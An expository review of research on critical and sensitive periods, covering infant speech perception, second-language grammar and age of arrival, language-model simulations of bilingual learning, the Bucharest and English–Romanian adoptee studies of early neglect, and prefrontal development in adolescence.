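Babies begin to specialize in the speech sounds around them before they can talk. In 1984, Janet Werker and Richard Tees reported a study of babies from English-speaking homes who had learned to turn their heads when a repeated syllable changed. At six to eight months, most of them noticed a change between two "t"-like sounds that Hindi distinguishes and English does not. By ten to twelve months, hardly any did, while babies from Hindi-speaking homes still noticed it.

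Babies also get better at hearing the sounds of their own language over the same months. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues tested whether American and Japanese babies could tell "r" from "l", a distinction Japanese does not make. At six to eight months, both groups were right about 64 percent of the time. By ten to twelve months, the American babies had risen to about 74 percent and the Japanese babies had fallen to about 60 percent.

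Kuhl's team also found that the change depends on how babies are exposed to the sounds. Nine-month-old Americans who played with a Mandarin speaker for twelve short sessions kept the ability to hear a Mandarin contrast, but babies who got the same material from a television or a loudspeaker did not. White-crowned sparrows can also learn songs from a live tutor at ages when they no longer learn from tapes.

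It is less clear whether a window has closed by the first birthday. Babies can also tell two languages apart by watching a silent face, and those who know only one of the languages lose this ability between six and eight months. *Age-related sensitive periods influence visual language discrimination in adults* tested whether the loss is already permanent at that age. Adults who had learned English by the age of six could still distinguish silent English from silent French, but those who had started later could not. The change that starts at six months may therefore remain reversible for some years. Even adults can partly reverse it. Japanese speakers get better at telling "r" from "l" after weeks of training, though they seldom become as good as native speakers. By the definitions used here, this is therefore a sensitive period, at least for contrasts that respond to training.

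### Immigrants and English grammar

In 1989, Jacqueline Johnson and Newport published the best-known test of second-language grammar. They recruited 46 native speakers of Korean or Chinese, mostly students and staff at an American university, who had arrived in the United States between the ages of 3 and 39 and lived there for at least three years. These participants and 23 native English speakers listened to 276 short English sentences and judged whether each was grammatical.

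| Age on arrival | Average score out of 276 |
|---|---|
| Native speakers | 269 |
| 3–7 | 269 |
| 8–10 | 256 |
| 11–15 | 236 |
| 17–39 | 210 |

Among people who arrived before about 16, age of arrival and score correlated at −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decline. Among later arrivals the correlation was only −0.16. Johnson and Newport concluded that the ability to learn grammar declines through childhood and levels off in adulthood. Newport later suggested that children learn better because they take in less at a time.

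Other researchers had trouble reproducing parts of Johnson and Newport's findings. When one team gave the same sentences to 61 native speakers of Spanish, scores kept falling with age of arrival even among people who had arrived as adults. If this result holds, either adults continue to lose some ability or the cause isn't a window that closes in the teens. *Robustness of critical period effects in second language acquisition*, which tested Hungarian immigrants, supports Johnson and Newport. The few adult arrivals who scored well tended to have strong analytic ability, which made no difference among those who had arrived as children. This suggests that adults learn grammar differently from children.

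Small samples may explain the conflict. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker, in *A critical period for second language acquisition* (2018), simulated thousands of studies by drawing random samples from their own very large dataset. With 69 people, the number in Johnson and Newport's study, the gap between the two correlations varied so much that every published result was within the expected range. The estimated age at which people could no longer reach a native level fell almost anywhere on the scale, and even with 275 people it was still very uncertain.

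Whether a learner scores within the native range also depends on which native speakers are tested. Johnson and Newport's came from a university, and *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* shows that a more educated sample can raise the bottom of the range. On a test of matching sentences to pictures, native speakers with an average of 15.9 years of education had a normal range of 89 to 100. In a sample closer to the British population, with an average of 13.7 years, the range was 83 to 100. An immigrant who scored 85 would fall within the native range only in the second comparison.

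### Separating the learning rate from the years of practice

Hartshorne and colleagues recruited their large sample with an online grammar quiz that guessed each person's native language and dialect. People shared the quiz more than 300,000 times on Facebook, and 669,498 participants provided usable data. They answered 132 questions, 95 of which counted toward the measure of grammar. About 246,000 had grown up with only English. Another 45,000 had learned English either from birth alongside another language or later while living almost entirely in English-speaking countries, and 267,000 had learned it mainly in other countries.

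The researchers wanted to find out how the ability to learn a language changes with age, which is different from how well people end up speaking. In their example, learning ability drops sharply at 15 and mastering a language takes ten years. People who start at 6 have only nine years before the drop, so they end up slightly less proficient. Final proficiency would therefore begin to decline at a starting age of 5, ten years before the ability itself declines. Researchers also can't measure this ability just by watching beginners, because adults usually learn faster than children in the first months, perhaps by using conscious strategies and their knowledge of their first language.

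The team therefore fitted a model in which proficiency rises toward a ceiling of 1:

proficiency = 1 − e^(−S)

S is the sum, over every year since first exposure, of r × E. Here r is the learning rate at that age, and E is a discount for people who get less English than someone who speaks nothing else. Suppose that E is 1 and that r is 0.3 until age 17 and 0.03 afterwards. A person who starts at 10 and takes the quiz at 40 has S = 7 × 0.3 + 23 × 0.03 = 2.79, which gives a proficiency of 0.94. For other starting ages the result at 40 is:

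| Starting age | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficiency at 40 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

People who start learning a language very young reach nearly the same final proficiency, because they all get close to the maximum. Final proficiency begins to fall at starting ages well below 17, because later starters' years of fast learning end before they get that close.

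The model handles the age confound by assuming a shape for learning. Suppose two people started at 12, and one was tested at 20 and the other at 21. The difference between their values of S is the learning rate at 20. Two people who started at 5 and were tested at the same two ages provide a second estimate. If the rate depends only on age, apart from the discount E, the estimates should agree, and with enough people a computer can find the curve for r that best fits all combinations of starting age and test age at once. This works only if the assumed shape is about right and 20-year-olds who take the quiz resemble 21-year-olds who do.

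In the best-fitting model, the learning rate stayed constant until age 17.4 and then declined. This model explained 89 percent of the variation in the averaged learning curves, compared with 66 percent for a model with a constant rate and 70 percent for one with a single drop and no further decline. People who moved into an English-speaking setting had to start by about age 10 to 12 to reach the level of those who had learned English and another language from birth. Those bilinguals still scored slightly below people who spoke only English, so age of first exposure can't explain every gap between learners and monolinguals. Native speakers kept improving slightly until about 30, later than researchers had assumed.

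Van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, reanalyzed the same data and rejected the single age of 17.4. They fitted each type of learner separately and compared Hartshorne and colleagues' model, in which the decline starts abruptly, with one in which the rate changes smoothly. The smooth model did better for monolinguals, bilinguals and people immersed in English early. The abrupt model did better only for people who started immersion later (with a break at age 19.0) and those who learned outside English-speaking countries (at 18.6). A biological clock should affect all these groups, so van der Slik and colleagues attribute the breaks to schooling and other changes in people's circumstances.

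This objection is serious but not decisive. Monolinguals and early starters are near the ceiling by 17, so a sudden drop in their learning rate would have little effect on their scores. Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, again put the end of the period in late adolescence, and Hartshorne (2023) listed a rebuttal to van der Slik and colleagues among his submitted papers. All of these analyses compare different people at different ages. Following a large group of learners from 15 to 25 would show more directly whether each person's learning slows, but nobody has done this.

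### What a bend in the curve would show

A steady decline in how well people learn a language as their starting age rises, from early childhood onward, could reflect a gradual loss of plasticity. Growing interference from the first language or growing demands on a person's time would explain it equally well. No age would mark the end of a period, so the term "critical period" would add nothing to the observation that starting younger is better. Gradual causes would not produce a sharp bend in the decline, so if there were one, researchers could look for its cause at the age where it occurred.

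In *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, Vanhove (2013) argues that researchers have mostly used the wrong statistics to look for a bend. Many compare correlations, as Johnson and Newport did, but a correlation depends on both how steeply scores fall with starting age and how scattered they are. Suppose scores drop by 2 points for each year of delay at every age, and starting ages in each group have a standard deviation of 4 years. If other influences add scatter with a standard deviation of 4.5 points to the children's scores, the correlation is −0.87. If the figure for adults is 20 points, their correlation is −0.37, even though the line has no bend. Adults may well vary more, because they differ more in education, motivation and opportunities to use the language.

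Vanhove reanalyzed tests of Russian speakers who had emigrated to Israel or North America, which the original researchers had taken as evidence for a critical period. *Plasticity, Variability and Age in Second Language Acquisition and Bilingualism* reports that a straight line and a bent one each explained more than 60 percent of the variation in both groups. When he allowed a bend at 18, the line for Israel stayed straight and the one for North America bent only slightly. Hakuta and colleagues also found no bend in American census data, though people had rated their own English on a four-point scale.

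Even if no one disputed the bend, it could have a social cause. Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the quiz study, told MIT News that many people leave home or start full-time work at about 17 or 18. Researchers could test this by comparing people who left full-time education at 16 with people who stayed until 25. If the bend came later for those who stayed longer, a change in the brain set by age would be an unlikely explanation.

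### Language models without a biological clock

Some psychologists think that learning a first language makes a second one hard to learn because the first becomes entrenched. In people, the brain always matures as experience accumulates, so the two effects are hard to separate. Artificial networks don't mature unless a programmer adds maturation, so researchers can use them to test whether learning alone is enough to make a second language hard.

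In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa text models on either German and English or Finnish and English. Some models alternated between the two languages from the start, and others finished the first before starting the second. Each model made six passes through 600 million tokens (pieces of text) per language. If models were like people, those that started the second language later would do worse in it and would retain the first.

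The models trained on English late did at least as well in it as those trained on it from the start, and they lost almost all of their first language once training on it stopped. Eight times as much training on each language did not reduce this loss.

The team then reduced the models' plasticity after the first language, using a method called elastic weight consolidation. It adds a penalty to the loss:

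penalty = λ × the sum over all weights of F × (new value − old value)²

F estimates how much the first language depends on a given weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. With λ at 20, moving a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 2 if F is 10, but only 0.02 if F is 0.1. With this penalty, the models kept much of their first language and learned the second one poorly, as adults tend to. The penalty directly discourages changes to weights the first language depends on, so this outcome is nearly built in. It shows that one restriction can produce both effects, but not that the brain uses a similar one.

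Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that critical period effects are not an inevitable result of learning, but that their evidence for an inborn mechanism is weak. They note that raising the learning rate again when the second language began, as developers usually do, may have restored plasticity that the models would otherwise have lost. The models' grammar was also imperfect. GPT-2 chose the grammatical sentence in a pair about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, while people agree with the test's answers 89 percent of the time.

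Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, examined a much smaller model trained in the same way and found that the penalty barely changed how its main layers represented sentences. This result is preliminary because it comes from a student project with a single training run per condition. The project also doesn't test for a critical period, because it never varied when the second language began.

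Text is a poor substitute for what a baby hears. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained speech models on recordings of parents talking to young children in English, Japanese and French, with about 80 to 105 hours per language. They stopped training on the first language at ten different points, then gave every model the same amount of training on the second. They tested whether each model could tell which of two similar sounds, such as the syllables "dig" and "dog", a third recording matched.

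Starting the second language later left accuracy the same or improved it. Longer training on the first language made its sounds more vulnerable to the second, the opposite of what happens in people. Still, no model that began with another language matched one trained only on English, so learning another language first did harm performance. The harm was greatest after the shortest first-language training, which is hard to reconcile with entrenchment.

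### Languages that adoptees have lost

Children adopted abroad often lose their first language completely. In 2003 Christophe Pallier and colleagues reported that adults who had been adopted from Korea by French families as children, some as late as age eight, could not recognize Korean sentences or words. A first language can evidently still be lost after eight years of use, whereas adults who emigrate rarely forget theirs.

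Traces of a forgotten first language can survive, however. Adoptees who left China as young children and grew up speaking French still show brain responses to Chinese sounds that resemble those of Chinese speakers. Korean adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands relearned Korean sound contrasts faster than people who had never heard the language. The advantage did not extend to grammar, where the adoptees in Sweden did worse than Swedes who had studied Korean but were not born in Korea.

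Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, reproduced much of this in speech-recognition models. They trained a model on German, for example, and switched it to French long before it had finished learning. Its accuracy in German fell to 25.9 percent, about what it could get by ignoring the sound and guessing from the preceding text. Its accuracy in French reached 93.6 percent, almost the same as the 93.7 percent of a model trained only on French.

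When the team retrained the model on German, it reached 70 percent accuracy in 14 percent fewer steps than a model that had never been trained on German. It also beat models that had started with English, so the benefit came mainly from having learned German rather than from having learned any earlier language. The traces were in the lowest four of the model's twelve encoder layers, which process simple features of sound. Swapping these layers with those of a model never trained on German removed much of the advantage.

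The team left out the usual late reduction in the learning rate, so the early traces' survival can't be explained by the model later ceasing to change. The rate was still rising while the model learned its first language. Plantinga and colleagues propose that low-level features persist because everything above them comes to depend on them. They argue that anyone claiming a biological window should have to show effects beyond those that learning produces without one.

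That seems fair for the adoptees, but it covers less than the phrase "critical period" suggests. The experiment varied how long the first language lasted, but never tested whether the same amount of German late in training left a weaker trace. People also relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material, even if they first learned it as adults. The switched models had no trouble with their new language, which agrees with the two earlier studies but differs from what happens to adult learners. Ordinary learning can thus explain why a lost language leaves a trace, but these models don't explain why a second language is hard to learn late.

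They do not address the late signers either. Constantinescu and colleagues left out first-language learning because a model would need years' worth of something else to learn before language, as a deaf child has.

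## How far can children recover from severe early neglect?

An infant in a badly run orphanage can miss almost every experience a young child normally gets, including conversation, play, touch, and a familiar adult who responds to crying. Deaf children who learn to sign late have missed early exposure to language, but most grew up in a family. Researchers first used monkeys to study how much a good home can later undo the effects of neglect.

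How well rhesus monkeys recovered from early isolation depended partly on the treatment they received, even when the damage had looked permanent. In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist Harry Harlow raised rhesus monkeys in isolation. Those that spent their first six months alone rocked, clutched themselves and avoided other monkeys after their release. Normal monkeys of the same age attacked them, and the isolated monkeys did not recover. In the early 1970s, Harlow and Stephen Suomi instead gave such monkeys normal three-month-old females as companions, which clung to them and did not attack. Within about half a year, the isolated monkeys behaved almost normally. Melinda Novak and Harlow reported in 1975 that even monkeys isolated for a full year improved greatly with young companions.

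### Foster care by lottery in Bucharest

In 2001, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, still the only randomized trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions. They screened 187 children in six Romanian institutions and excluded 51 for medical reasons. The remaining 136 were 6 to 31 months old, with an average age of 22 months. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers assigned the children to two groups by drawing names from a hat. Half went to foster families, which the project paid and supported with social workers. The other half stayed in "care as usual", which at first meant the institution. The researchers also followed 72 children who lived with their own families.

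Foster parents who could choose might have taken the healthiest children. Because a lottery assigned the children instead, a reliable difference between the two groups is very probably an effect of foster care.

The project never made a child stay in an institution, and many children in the care-as-usual group later moved to families. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, children in the two groups had spent anywhere from 4 to 100 percent of their lives in institutions. The researchers still compare the children by their original assignment, which keeps the comparison fair but probably understates the harm of never leaving an institution.

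At 54 months, the foster children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for care as usual and 109 for children who had always lived with their families, so foster care had closed only about a fifth of the gap. Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, found that the foster care group was still 9 points ahead of the care-as-usual group at age 18. They attributed part of this lead to better caregiving and more secure attachment, although the program had aimed to improve relationships rather than intelligence.

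To measure attachment at 42 months, the researchers watched how each child behaved when a caregiver left the room briefly and came back. A securely attached child seeks comfort from the caregiver and then returns to playing. To measure brain activity, they used electrodes on the scalp to record the alpha rhythm, a wave of about ten cycles per second that grows stronger as children mature and was weak in the institutions. These and other results varied in how much they depended on the age at which a child joined a foster family:

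| Outcome | Foster care compared with care as usual | Did age at placement matter? |
|---|---|---|
| IQ at 54 months | 8 points higher | Yes, higher if placed before 24 months |
| IQ at 8 years | Higher | Only for speed of processing |
| Secure attachment at 42 months | 49% against 18% | Yes, more common if placed before 24 months |
| Alpha rhythm at 8 years | Stronger in children placed early | Yes, near normal if placed before 24 months |
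| Anxiety or depression at 54 months | 22% against 44% | No |
| Body mass index and waist at 22 years | Higher | No clear effect |
| Long-term blood sugar at 22 years | No clear difference | Yes, higher if placed later |

Two years of age is a convenient dividing line but may not be a natural boundary. Children placed before 18 months had an average IQ of about 85 at 54 months, compared with 87 for those placed between 18 and 24 months, 78 for those placed between 24 and 30 months, and 72 for those placed later. The groups were small, and the lottery determined which children left an institution but not how old they were when they left.

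The psychiatric benefits also shifted with age. Foster care halved anxiety and depression at 54 months but had no clear effect on disruptive behavior. At 12, it reduced disruptive behavior but had no clear effect on anxiety and depression. A later analysis of nearly two decades of data found benefits from 30 months to late adolescence. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that children who stayed with their first foster family did better than those who had to move, and that the difference was largest in adolescence. However, children were not randomly assigned to stay or move, and their difficulties may have caused some of the moves.

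The higher weight in the table comes from the most recent follow-up, *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (Mens, Jopling and colleagues, 2026). They suggest that the foster children's rapid catch-up growth may have continued into unhealthy weight gain, but they had too few participants to estimate this precisely (47 adults from foster care and 46 from care as usual). A better home can evidently improve a child's mind and relationships without improving every aspect of health.

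### Romanian children in British families

After Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime fell in 1989, British families adopted many children from Romanian institutions. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 Romanian children and 52 children adopted within the United Kingdom before six months of age. Most of the Romanian children had entered an institution in their first weeks. They had little food, poor hygiene and hardly any individual care, then moved suddenly into stable and mostly well-off homes at ages from 2 weeks to 43 months.

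The researchers divide the Romanian children by whether they spent more or less than six months in an institution, because earlier analyses had found that problems rose sharply beyond that point. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) compared the groups at ages 6, 11 and 15 and again at 22 to 25. Those with less than six months of deprivation resembled the British adoptees on most measures. But this group included 21 children who had come directly from their own homes, so its good results may understate the harm of a short stay.

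Adults who had spent longer in institutions still had higher rates of autistic symptoms, inattention and overactivity, and disinhibited social engagement, which means being too familiar with strangers. Their circumstances were also worse on average:

| In young adulthood | British adoptees | Under 6 months | Over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No qualifications beyond those usually taken at 16 | 19% | 33% | 40% |
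| Unemployed | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| Used mental health services between 15 and 23 | 10% | 23% | 43% |

Anxiety and depression developed differently. The groups had almost identical levels of symptoms at age 6, but by their early twenties the adults with long deprivation had far more. *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* traced part of the increase to unemployment and poor friendships, which followed from their earlier developmental problems. Early neglect can thus lead to anxiety and depression at 23 without directly damaging the circuits that control mood.

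The most hopeful finding is the recovery in IQ. Many children with long deprivation had an IQ below 80 at ages 6 and 11, but by adulthood they were no more likely than the British adoptees to score that low. Their recovery may not have been complete. In a later study of 88 of the adoptees, those who had lived in institutions still had an average IQ about 11 points below that of the British group.

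Some people also did much better than average. Of the 72 people with long deprivation who took part in the adult follow-up, 15 had shown none of the main problems at any assessment, while 18 had met the criteria for at least one problem at every assessment. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues suspect that genetic differences contributed to the resilience of those without problems. The results may also reflect unusually robust survivors, because by some estimates infections killed 40 percent of the children in these institutions each winter.

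Sonuga-Barke and colleagues concluded that years of good family life did not seem to reduce the lasting effects. Professional help may do more. In *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) report that adoptees who had received psychological therapy or special educational support by age 11 improved more by adulthood in autistic symptoms, attention, social disinhibition and IQ than those who had not.

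This doesn't establish that the help caused the improvement. Forty percent of the children with more autistic symptoms had received therapy, compared with 14 percent of those with fewer, and children with severe symptoms have more room to improve. Before the researchers adjusted for other influences, even bullying and family difficulties were associated with improvement in autistic symptoms, though they are unlikely to have caused it. The links with professional help remained after the adjustment. They were also broadly similar in size when the researchers divided the children by the severity of their autistic symptoms, although many were not statistically significant in the milder group.

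### Smaller brains twenty years later

Mackes, Golm and colleagues (2020), in *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, scanned 67 of the Romanian adoptees who had lived in institutions and 21 of the British adoptees, at an average age of about 25. The Romanian group's brains were 8.6 percent smaller than the British group's. Each additional month in an institution was associated with a brain volume 3 cubic centimeters, or 0.27 percent, smaller. Brain size statistically accounted for about half of the 11-point IQ gap between the groups.

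The link between time in the institution and adult brain size remained after the researchers adjusted for height, birth weight and genetic variants related to brain size. Underfeeding is harder to rule out, because a child's weight at adoption only narrowly missed statistical significance as a predictor of adult brain size (p = 0.06) and nobody had recorded what the children ate.

After adjustment for overall brain size, part of the right temporal lobe was larger in the Romanian group, and those with a larger volume there had fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder. Mackes and colleagues suggest that this region had compensated for losses elsewhere. With only one set of scans, we can't tell whether it grew more after adoption or lost less tissue in adolescence.

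### A window or a dose?

Both studies seem to show that children must reach a family early, before some window closes. But children who leave an institution earlier have also spent less time there. For each child,

age at leaving = age at entry + time in the institution

Mackes and colleagues explain that nearly all the children in the study of adoptees entered institutions at about the same age. If everyone enters at birth, age at leaving equals time in the institution, so the study could not identify a window. King's College London's announcement mistakenly gave the opposite reason, that the children had entered at different ages.

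Suppose Ana spends her first year in an institution and Ion spends his first two years in one, and that Ana later scores 5 points below normal and Ion 10. Two explanations fit these scores exactly. Each year of neglect may lower a child's score by 5 points, at whatever age it happens. Or children may need a family early in life, and lose 5 points for every year they wait for one.

Maria, who lives with her family for her first year and in an institution for her second, could help separate these explanations. If only the time spent in an institution matters, she loses 5 points, as Ana does. If children need a family early, she should lose little or nothing, because she had one. If the second year is an especially vulnerable time, she should lose more than Ana. Maria can also be compared with Ion, who leaves at the same age after a different length of stay.

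Real children like Maria would complicate the comparison because losing parents they knew could harm them in a way that Ana never experienced. As with the kittens, the time since the deprivation ended would matter too. Even if it were ethical, randomly assigning children to leave an institution at different ages would not separate the effects of age from those of length of stay, because children who left later would also have stayed longer.

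In 1965, Harlow's group reported that monkeys isolated for the second six months of life were less severely affected than monkeys isolated for the first six, although the monkeys isolated later became unusually aggressive. Both groups were isolated for the same length of time, so the timing of isolation seems to matter for monkeys.

The sharp rise in problems after six months among the Romanian adoptees does not settle the question for humans, because children might need a family before they are six months old, or they might be able to tolerate about six months of neglect at any age. The steady loss of brain volume is also ambiguous because it could reflect accumulating harm or a gradual decline in the capacity to recover. The Bucharest project cannot test for a window in the first six months because none of its children left an institution before that age.

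### Neglect and danger

In 2014, Katie McLaughlin and Margaret Sheridan proposed that researchers distinguish deprivation from threat. Deprivation is the absence of stimulation and care that a child would normally receive, and threat is violence or the danger of it. A child left alone in a cot experiences mainly deprivation, while a child with an attentive but violent father experiences mainly threat. Counting both as "adversity" could hide differences in their effects.

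One account holds that deprivation mainly impairs language and cognitive control (the ability to hold a goal in mind and resist distraction), possibly because unused synapses are lost early. In this account, threat mainly changes how a child detects danger and learns fear. *The effects of early life adversity on children's mental health* reports that deprivation fairly consistently goes with a thinner or smaller cortex in frontal and parietal areas used for attention and planning. One measure of the brain's long-distance fibers also tends to be lower after deprivation but higher after trauma.

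The distinction is harder to apply to the Romanian institutions, because the children lacked stimulation but were probably also under chronic stress, and many were hungry. Findings on the amygdala, which is important in learning fear, are also inconsistent. Some studies found it enlarged in children who had lived in institutions, whereas Mackes and colleagues found no difference in adults.

### Does adversity make the brain mature early?

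Early adversity may also speed up development and so close windows of plasticity too soon. Bridget Callaghan and Nim Tottenham proposed a version of this in 2016 for the circuits that control emotion. Young rats separated from their mothers begin to learn fear in an adult way earlier than other pups. In 2013, Dylan Gee, Tottenham and colleagues reported that children who had lived in institutions showed a pattern of activity between the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex that is more typical of adolescents. Early maturity of these circuits might at first help a child who has no parent to provide protection, but limit later learning.

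The human evidence is mixed, partly because findings differ by the kind of adversity. Natalie Colich, McLaughlin and colleagues pooled dozens of studies in 2020 and found that threat was associated with earlier puberty and faster cellular aging, but deprivation was not.

The Bucharest scans are especially useful because the children were randomly assigned to foster care or care as usual. The cortex normally gets thinner in adolescence. According to Medical Xpress' *Early deprivation continues to affect brain development well into adolescence, researchers find* (2022), some regions thinned more between ages 9 and 16 in the foster care group than in the care-as-usual group, and they thinned most in children placed in foster care before 24 months. This looks more like slow development in the care-as-usual group, although their cortex might instead have thinned before the first scan.

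Experiments on vision also suggest that missing input and stress could have opposite effects. Darkness delays the closing of the critical period in the visual cortex, while early stress makes some inhibitory cells in the mouse hippocampus mature sooner. The stress hormone that acts on astrocytes is one possible link between stress and closure. But early maturation doesn't show that a critical period has closed. To show closure in children, researchers would have to give the same new experience to children with different histories and find that it changed some less than others. None of the human studies described here did this.

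### Damage or adaptation?

Bruce Ellis and Willem Frankenhuis argue that some effects of a harsh childhood are adaptations to it. A child who expects danger may do well to notice threats quickly, even if this makes it harder to concentrate in school. Similarly, in an institution where staff change every few hours, a child who approaches any adult may get more attention than one who waits for a favorite. The same behavior becomes a problem once the child has a family.

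This is plausible, but people can invent a possible use for almost any trait. A stronger prediction is that people from harsh backgrounds do better than others at particular tasks. In 2015, Chiraag Mittal and colleagues reported that adults with unpredictable childhoods were better at switching between tasks when they felt uncertain, though worse at holding back a response. Later tests of such "hidden talents" have had mixed results.

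The adoptees' smaller brains are weak evidence for adaptation, since they were associated with lower IQ and more attention problems, and no one has shown a corresponding advantage. Mackes and colleagues say their data can't show whether the cause was adaptation to expected hardship, a lack of necessary experience, or damage from stress. Each explanation could account for different effects.

### What orphanages tell us about ordinary homes

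In *The Myth of the First Three Years* (1999), John Bruer argued that campaigners had used findings on critical periods to alarm ordinary parents. Almost any home provides the experiences that critical periods require, such as patterned light, speech and a regular caregiver. Evidence that children are harmed by lacking these experiences does not show that they benefit from extra amounts. Bruer made a similar point about the rats that grew extra synapses in cages with toys. They were compared with rats in bare cages, which are a deprived environment, so the result may be weak evidence about the effects of enriching a normal one. He also noted that people learn reading, mathematics and most other school subjects well after age three.

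The findings on the Romanian adoptees give Bruer's argument some support. If children can spend several months in a terrible institution and show little measurable effect later, an ordinary baby is unlikely to suffer permanently from having too few educational toys.

Neglect is a matter of degree, and even some children who live with their parents get little conversation or attention. *Differential Associations of Deprivation and Threat With Cognitive Control and Fear Conditioning* extends the idea of deprivation to these children and notes that the risk of it is higher in poor families. The Abecedarian Project, a randomized trial that began in North Carolina in 1972, gave infants from poor families full-time educational child care until they were five. At 21, they scored about four IQ points higher than the control group and were more than twice as likely to have attended a four-year college.

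That trial shows that good early care can help disadvantaged children, but not that the first three years are a critical period. The researchers also randomly chose some of the children to get extra help in their first three years at school, and this help had much weaker effects. But it was also far less intensive than full-time child care, so the difference could again be due to the children's age, the amount of help, or both.

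Money alone seems to do less. Baby's First Years, an American trial with 1,000 low-income mothers, gave some of them $333 a month after their baby's birth and others $20. In early results, the babies' brain activity seemed to differ between the two groups at age one. At age four, the researchers found no clear difference in brain activity, language or cognitive control.

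## Is adolescence a second sensitive period?

Some researchers think that adolescence, from about age 10 to the early twenties, is a second period, after early childhood, when experience has unusually strong effects. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Kathryn Mills suggested in 2014 that adolescence is a sensitive period for learning about the social world. A year later Delia Fuhrmann, Lisa Knoll and Blakemore extended the idea to memory and to the effects of stress and drugs. In 2018 Bart Larsen and Beatriz Luna argued for a critical period in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that helps people plan and resist impulses.

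Evolution gives some reason to expect a second sensitive period in adolescence. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* (2021) points out that by adolescence children have already had the experiences that only caregivers can provide, and that peers become a critical source of new ones. Nearly every adolescent meets friends, rivals and possible partners at about the same stage of life. Greenough and colleagues thought that evolution could let experiences this reliable shape the brain's wiring.

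To show that adolescence is a second sensitive period, researchers would have to give children, adolescents and adults the same experience and find a larger or more lasting effect in the adolescents. Comparing adolescents only with adults is not enough, because if children respond as strongly as adolescents do, sensitivity declines gradually from childhood and there is no second period.

Very few human experiments meet this standard. In 2016 Knoll, Fuhrmann, Blakemore and colleagues trained 633 people aged 11 to 33 for up to 20 days on several skills, including reasoning about patterns of shapes. On the reasoning task, people aged about 16 and over improved more than those aged 11 to 13. The adults did as well as the older teenagers, so there was no sign of a sensitive period ending.

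### The late-maturing prefrontal cortex

The biological argument is that the changes that open and close the critical period in visual cortex recur later in the prefrontal cortex. Most of the evidence comes from rodents. *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA* (Nardou, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) puts weaning in mice at day 21, the onset of puberty at day 28, sexual maturity at day 42 and early adulthood at day 60.

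Hormones seem to start some of the changes. In 2017 David Piekarski, Linda Wilbrecht and colleagues removed the ovaries of female mice before puberty, and this prevented the normal rise in inhibition in the frontal cortex. When they gave young mice ovarian hormones early, inhibition rose early.

PV interneurons also mature late in this region. *Prefrontal Cortex Dysfunction as a Precipitating Factor for Schizophrenia and Depression* (2026) reports that they make much more parvalbumin between about day 45 and day 55, well after the critical period for ocular dominance has ended. In rats, excitatory input to these cells roughly doubles during adolescence, according to *Maturational Changes in Prefrontal and Amygdala Circuits in Adolescence*. In monkeys, however, inhibitory cells in one prefrontal area lose excitatory synapses over the same period, so the details may differ in primates.

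Dopamine, which influences how strongly synapses change, reaches the prefrontal cortex late too. *The role of dopamine and endocannabinoid systems in prefrontal cortex development* (Peters and Naneix, 2022) describes how the dopamine system there is still maturing in adolescence. Lauren Reynolds, Cecilia Flores and colleagues showed in 2018 that some dopamine axons in adolescent mice are still growing toward the prefrontal cortex. These axons start in the midbrain and grow past the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain important for learning about rewards.

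Myelin, one of the brakes on plasticity, takes especially long to develop in people. Daniel Miller, Chet Sherwood and colleagues reported in 2012 that the chimpanzee cortex has its adult amount of myelin by about sexual maturity, whereas the human cortex keeps adding myelin past the end of adolescence.

These late changes fit a general sequence. *Development of the rodent prefrontal cortex* (2025) describes sensory areas as largely mature by adolescence, when the prefrontal cortex is still losing synapses and reorganizing. In 2023, Valerie Sydnor and colleagues looked for a similar sequence in brain scans of 1,033 people aged 8 to 23. They measured slow fluctuations in activity, which they took as an indirect sign of plasticity. In sensory and motor areas, the fluctuations shrank throughout this age range. In association areas, which combine information from several sources, they grew until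 about the middle of adolescence and then began to shrink.

These findings make a late sensitive period in the prefrontal cortex plausible, but in visual cortex, maturing inhibition first opens the critical period and later helps to close it. A rise in parvalbumin could therefore mean that a sensitive period is starting or ending. Researchers can find out which only by changing a young animal's experience or brain activity and seeing which effects last.

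In 2022, Laura Benoit, Christoph Kellendonk and colleagues reduced activity in the part of the thalamus that sends signals to the prefrontal cortex in mice from 20 to 50 days of age. As adults, the mice had trouble adjusting when the rule of a task changed. The same treatment for the same length of time in adulthood had no lasting effect. This is good evidence that the prefrontal cortex needs normal input while it develops, though the treatment began when the mice had only just reached weaning age.

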